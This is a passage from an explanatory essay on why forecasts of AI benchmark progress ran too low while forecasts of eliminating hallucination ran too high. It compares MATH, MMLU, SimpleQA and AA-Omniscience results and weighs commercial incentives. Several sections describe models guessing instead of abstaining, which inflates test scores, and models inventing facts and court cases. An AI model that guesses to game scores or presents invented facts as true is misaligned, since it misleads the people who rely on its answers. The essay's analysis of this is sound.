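| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 68% |

The forecasters had considered both results extremely unlikely. Their forecast for MATH in 2025 was above 50%, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high, and models reached that level three years early. He thought most AI researchers would have made even worse forecasts. When his group released MATH, someone told them it was pointless because the problems were far beyond what models could do.

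Hypermind's website limited how wide a range people could enter, which made some forecasts look more confident than the forecasters were. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group that had a good record and used a tool without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that scores on MATH would exceed 50.3% even by 2026.

A later comparison, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, found smaller misses. Most of the 421 forecasters were early in their careers in AI. Around the start of 2025, they forecast benchmark scores for the end of that year. The table shows some of the results. The starting scores for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath include OpenAI's o3.

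| Test | Subject | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Programming | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasters were unusually bullish. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They still underpredicted progress on two of the four tests. They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

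### An average score and every answer

The best model's score of 50.3% on MATH counted as a major success, even though the model got about half the problems wrong. Nobody would say that a chatbot had largely eliminated hallucination if half its answers were false.

The two kinds of progress look more alike when measured by errors. In ten months, the share of MATH problems that the best model got wrong fell 47%, from 93.1% to 49.7%. In the nine months between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the share of SimpleQA questions answered wrong fell 39%, from 61% to 37%. Forecasters had expected MATH errors to fall by only 6%, so the actual drop far exceeded their predictions, while the drop on SimpleQA still left OpenAI far from what Altman and Suleyman had led people to expect.

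The wording of many failed forecasts fits this explanation. Sutskever hoped to address hallucination "completely", LexisNexis advertised "100%", and Suleyman wrote "largely eliminated". Even the bullish forecasters of 2025 guessed too high on SWE-bench Verified, the one test in the table where they expected models to score near the top. Their forecast of 88% would have required models to eliminate 58% of the failures that remained after o3, but models eliminated 33%.

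Epoch AI found that 87% of those programming problems could be solved by at least one of the many models it had run. Most of the missing points were therefore on problems that some model could solve, but no single model solved them all. Epoch suggests that chance may also have contributed, and one overprediction out of four is weak evidence of a general rule.

Steinhardt's contest included a similar case, adversarial CIFAR-10, in which a program has to identify images that someone has subtly altered to fool it. Progress on this test was somewhat slower than forecast, while progress on the contest's other three tests was faster. An adversarial test is closer to a test of every answer than of average performance, because the program gets credit for an image only if it withstands the attack.

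Forecasters were much too optimistic on the Metaculus question about a fivefold reduction in hallucination, which would still leave plenty of false answers. Suleyman's reported threshold allowed a 20% failure rate, and GPT-5 without web search missed it by a wide margin on SimpleQA. People therefore overestimated how fast the average hallucination rate would fall, as well as how close models would come to perfection.

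### Forecasters with something to sell

Altman, Suleyman, Sutskever and Habib all worked for companies that built language models or sold tools for building with them. The legal publishers were advertising. Crovitz had a stake too, because his company, NewsGuard, was earning money from one of the remedies he expected to work. He mentions that Microsoft licensed NewsGuard's ratings of news sources for its Copilot assistant.

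People without such products were often more cautious. According to Fortune (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu predicted in January 2024 that AI would disappoint everyone that year, and said there was "no quick fix" for hallucination. Traders on Manifold, who gain or lose depending on how accurate they are, gave a 5% to 8% chance that hallucination would be fixed by the end of 2025.

The Manifold prices are only weak evidence for this explanation. They date from 2025, when traders could try the latest chatbots and were forecasting only months ahead, whereas Altman and Suleyman were forecasting two years ahead. Metaculus is a fairer comparison because its scored forecasters answered a similar question in the same month as the two executives. Most of these forecasters had no obvious product to promote, yet they were about as optimistic as the executives.

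Some people who sold AI products were also cautious, including Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Shane Orlick of Jasper, whom O'Brien quoted alongside Altman. Gates, whose former company, Microsoft, was OpenAI's main investor, expected a model to take longer to pass a biology exam than it did.

Forecasters with a good record sometimes expect too little progress, but not always. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about future risks and technologies. Some were experts, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their answers with what had happened by 2025. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given it only a 2.3% chance of doing so that early, and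 experts had given it 8.6%.

The same people were far too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 or less per kilogram, but it cost $7.50. So asking for careful numerical forecasts doesn't make people pessimistic about technology in general.

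How people make their forecasts may matter as much as what they sell. In 2022 Steinhardt thought AI experts had underestimated progress even more than professional forecasters had. A year later the experts did better than the forecasters. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) suggests that effort was part of the reason, because the earlier opinions came from hallway conversations, while the later ones were written, numerical forecasts with a small reward for accuracy. Altman made his forecast while answering an audience question, and Suleyman made his in a post on X.

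Commercial interest probably made the claims bolder, especially in advertisements. But someone who always expected rapid progress would have been right about MATH and wrong about hallucination, regardless of who employed them. The difference between the two records therefore has more to do with the questions than with the forecasters.

### A target that moves

MATH contained the same problems when people made the forecasts as when the forecasts came due. Hallucination tests change much more, because testers often build them from questions that current models get wrong. OpenAI did this with SimpleQA, and Artificial Analysis later removed the easiest questions from AA-Omniscience.

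Building a test from questions that a model got wrong can hide much of the progress later models make. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a tester builds a new test from those 100. The model's error rate jumps from 10% to 100%. If the next model gets half of the new test right, and all of the other 900 questions, its error rate is 50% on the new test but would be only 5% on the original.

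Changes in how people use chatbots also make these forecasts harder to meet. Altman's forecast that people would stop discussing hallucination failed partly because they came to rely on chatbots for more important work.

A changing standard can't explain most of the other misses, though. SimpleQA has been public since October 2024, and GPT-5 got over 40% of its questions wrong from memory ten months later. The broadcasters who tested chatbots in 2025 asked a question as simple as who the pope was. Lawyers were still submitting invented court cases in 2026, a problem that had made the news in 2023.

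Even a test with fixed questions needs rules about what help a model can use. The official best score on MATH in June 2023 was 69.6%. Weeks later GPT-4 reached 84.3% when it could run code, but the forecasting question didn't allow calculators, because they make many of the problems easy.

Web search makes a similar difference to how often models hallucinate. With search, GPT-5's reasoning version got about 95% of SimpleQA right. If Suleyman had named that test in 2023 and allowed search, his forecast would have come true by the 20% threshold and even by a 5% one. But he named no test, and chatbots with search did much worse on the news in the broadcasters' results.

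### Answering more or inventing less

When a model learns to count letters or add in base 8, it gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so no developer has a reason to hold that improvement back. But one of the most effective ways to reduce invented facts is to have the model answer fewer questions, and some of the answers it withholds would have been right.

Companies had reasons to prefer models that answered, even if they sometimes hallucinated. A few months after his forecast in New Delhi, Altman told the Dreamforce conference that "a lot of value from these systems" was closely tied to their hallucinations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI's Sam Altman*. Orlick called hallucinations "an added bonus" for Jasper's customers, who used them for marketing ideas. In June 2025, as the period covered by Altman's forecast was ending, Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) argued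 that developers could do more about the problem but were putting speed and scale first.

Developers also compete on the tests that customers and journalists follow. Hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction", according to the 2025 AI Index, a yearly report on the field that Kalai and colleagues quote. By contrast, some people who forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified expected rapid progress because developers paid close attention to that test. Anthropic often listed it first when announcing a model, and some developers had staff whose job was to raise the score.

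This explanation fits the measurements better than the others. GPT-4.5 learned more facts but still almost never abstained, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got slightly fewer SimpleQA questions right than o4-mini but gave far fewer false answers. On AA-Omniscience, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made about half as many errors as Gemini 3 Pro, with almost the same accuracy. Greater ability alone would not have produced these sudden drops in false answers; developers also had to change what they rewarded. The explanation also shows why elementary reasoning errors, where developers faced no such trade-off, disappeared sooner than invented facts about niche subjects.

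The legal research tools fit this explanation less well. Lawyers would usually rather have no answer than a false one, so the publishers had good reason to make their products cautious. Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI gave no complete answer to more than 60% of the questions, but it still hallucinated on about 17% of them. In early 2026, four leading models also guessed far too often when the question stated a heavy penalty for errors. Developers' choices can't fully explain these errors, because avoiding them also depends on a model's ability to identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

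### Which misses people remember

People forget dull forecasts and repeat the spectacularly wrong ones, which they tend to make bolder in the retelling. Basheer turned Altman's hedged answer into a promise to "fix" hallucination, and Chen's post that GPT-5 would be AGI got twenty times as many likes as his correction. Hoffman's supposed claim that hallucination would go away in three months comes from Marcus, his opponent in the argument. The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025) quotes Marcus recalling it two years later.

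Memorable errors can mislead in the same way. The panel on which Habib made his forecast also discussed an Air Canada chatbot that had given a passenger wrong information about refunds for bereavement travel. The airline told Royle that the chatbot did not use AI and that its technology predated systems such as ChatGPT.

The famous underpredictions went through the same filter. The 50.3% result on MATH came out on the day Steinhardt's first forecasts came due. If it had come out a day later, it would have missed the deadline, and the best-known failure to foresee AI progress would have been much smaller. A year later, Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH was slightly too high, though his forecast for MMLU was too low.

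Steinhardt's 2022 results can't stand for all forecasts about AI. A review by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy mentions a 2021 analysis of a larger set of forecasts, covering 64 resolved AI questions. The analysis found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred, so the forecasters in that sample did not consistently underestimate progress.

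But selection after the fact can't explain the main failures. O'Brien reported Altman's forecast in August 2023, and Crovitz discussed Suleyman's later that year, long before either deadline. Altman and Suleyman ran companies that built language models, so their opinions were already newsworthy. The Metaculus question on a fivefold reduction also opened two years before anyone knew the answer. Selection probably explains why Chen and Hoffman appear in the table, and it may make the optimists look worse as a group than they were.

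### Whether the two records conflict

A model can beat every forecast of its accuracy and still guess whenever it doesn't have the answer. Scores on tests such as MATH and MMLU can't show whether a model is guessing. Kalai and colleagues list the hardest MATH problems and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, among the tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

The 2022 result on MMLU shows how much guessing could contribute to a score. The questions have four options, so a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. Suppose a model can answer some questions correctly without guessing and picks an option at random on the rest. To score 68%, it has to answer about 57% of the questions without guessing and guess on the other 43%, which adds about 11 points. It also gives a false answer to 32% of the questions. If it abstained instead of guessing, it would give no false answers, but its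 score would fall to 57%, which happens to be almost exactly what the forecasters had predicted.

The calculation is only an illustration, because real models are rarely completely ignorant or completely certain. But it shows that the habit that produces hallucinations also raises scores on the tests where models did better than expected. Forecasts of progress on hallucination therefore ran too high partly for the same reason that forecasts of those test scores ran too low.

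Accuracy limits how often a model can hallucinate on a test. A model that gets 95% of the questions right, for example, can get at most 5% wrong. Within that limit, accuracy is a poor guide to the error rate. Even a perfect forecast of the accuracy of o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA would not have shown that o4-mini, the older model, would make almost three times as many errors.

More ability can make abstaining harder. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A small model that has learned no Māori can simply respond "I don't know", but a larger one that has learned some has to estimate whether it has learned enough to answer.

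In 2023, Suleyman treated the two kinds of progress as one, expecting larger models to be easier to control and therefore more truthful. He was right that models would become far more capable, but even someone who knew exactly how capable GPT-5 would be could not have predicted from that how often OpenAI would train it to abstain from answering.

### Too early or never

Many of the overpredictions look better if their deadlines are extended by a year or two. OpenAI's tests with web search came close to the fivefold reduction on Metaculus five weeks after the deadline, though the comparison was with o3 instead of GPT-4. Good experimental evidence now supports Habib's idea that models already had much of the information they needed to abstain. The best models rarely invent references in a literature review, and Gemini 4 Carbon met Suleyman's reported threshold on AA-Omniscience at one setting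 less than a year after the end of 2025.

Missing the date still matters. A law firm that bought a research tool in 2024 because it believed hallucination was nearly solved could not have used the models of 2026 to check its work. And if a forecaster can always add another year, no result can show that the forecast was wrong. Suleyman's forecast was useful because it gave a date, so it has to be judged by that date.

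Other people take the missed forecasts as a sign of a lasting limit, and Kalai and colleagues partly agree. They write that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer that anyone can find, however large the model or good its search. They also cite two theoretical studies showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text will either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones.

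A model that only repeats true sentences from its training text will never be wrong, but it can't say anything new. Each new kind of sentence a model produces makes it more useful but also gives it another way to be wrong. The theory doesn't establish how much usefulness a model has to give up to avoid errors, and Suzuki and colleagues showed that the chance of hallucination can in principle be made arbitrarily small.

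The limit is therefore a good reason to reject forecasts of perfection, such as Sutskever's "completely", for a model that people can ask anything, but not to reject forecasts that errors will become rare. Most of the forecasts in the table predicted only that errors would become rare, and the evidence suggests that their timing was wrong. Between September and November 2026, the share of AA-Omniscience questions that Anthropic's best model answered incorrectly fell from 24% to about 12%, even though the newer version of the test was harder.

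But time alone may not change how often models guess. Even after that improvement, Claude Fable 5.2 gave false answers to about 57% of the questions it didn't get right, more than twice the rate of Claude 4.5 Haiku a year earlier. The rate for Google's models fell from 88% to about 4% over the same year. If the forecasts were wrong only about timing, the leading developers' rates should have moved in the same direction.
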